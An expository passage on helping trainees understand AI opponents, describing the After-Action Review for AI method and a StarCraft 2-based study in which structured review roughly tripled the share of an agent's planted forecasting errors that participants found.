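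Explanations often change beliefs less than instructors hope. Gero and colleagues cite research on science teaching in which students did not learn the model exactly as taught and found their first ideas hard to change. Trainers may therefore get better results by explaining an opponent before people form their own theories about it. They could also avoid presenting it as a person. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, fewer people used the AI for everything when it had no human-like features, but the researchers removed those features all at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

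Another approach is to give people a method for working it out themselves. The US Army developed the after-action review so that soldiers could discuss what happened in an exercise and why. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts it for judging an AI agent. A facilitator explains the setting and what the agent is trying to do. For each decision, the group discusses what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what they learned. At the end, they draw conclusions from all the decisions. Participants in these early studies said the method helped them organise their thoughts. Some also proved the agent's predictions wrong when they could see an explanation of how it made them.

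In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether the method itself made the difference. They recruited 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a course on AI, and showed them an AI playing a game based on *StarCraft 2* in which two sides buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. All participants received a 30- to 40-minute tutorial and could see a diagram of the moves the AI had considered and the outcome it predicted for each.

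The diagrams contained ten errors the AI had made, some of which the researchers had exaggerated so that people could notice them. In one, the AI predicted that it would face two soldiers of a certain type on the next turn, although the enemy had only one building that could produce them, and it could make only one per turn. In another, the AI forecast a near-certain win for one move and a near-certain loss for a nearly identical one.

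Half the participants searched for problems however they liked. The other half followed the review method. They had to explain what the AI had done, why they thought it had done so and what they would change, and finish considering one possible move before going on to the next.

| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
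| Share of reports that were real errors | 18% | 12% |

The review group found about three times as many of the errors as the other group. Reporting twice as many problems would have helped, but a larger share of their reports was also correct. They still missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and most of what they reported was not on the researchers' list. The other group found only 8% of the errors, though they also had more than half an hour of instruction and a full view of the AI's forecasts. This is a reason for caution about tutorials, but the experiment can't show how much the tutorial helped because every group had one.

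The participants watched the AI but never played against it. They had time to think, and they could see forecasts that an opponent would normally keep hidden. The researchers had also told them that the AI would lose and that their job was to find problems, whereas a trainee who has just lost a fight may not suspect that the AI made mistakes. It is also unclear which part of the method helped, because the review group had extra questions, a fixed order of work and the option to label each problem. Finding an error in a diagram also isn't quite the same as predicting what the AI will do next.

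The method would still be easy to try after an exercise, because military instructors already review what the trainees did. They could spend the last ten minutes of the review on the opponent. In the two-intercept exercise, the trailing aircraft drifted wide when the trainee turned away. The instructor would ask what it should have done, and the trainee would say that it should have followed. The trainee would then have to list the possible reasons it didn't, including that the operator was controlling it, before deciding that the software had lost track of the trainee. The instructor could finish by asking what the aircraft would do if the trainee turned at twice the range, then run that scenario.
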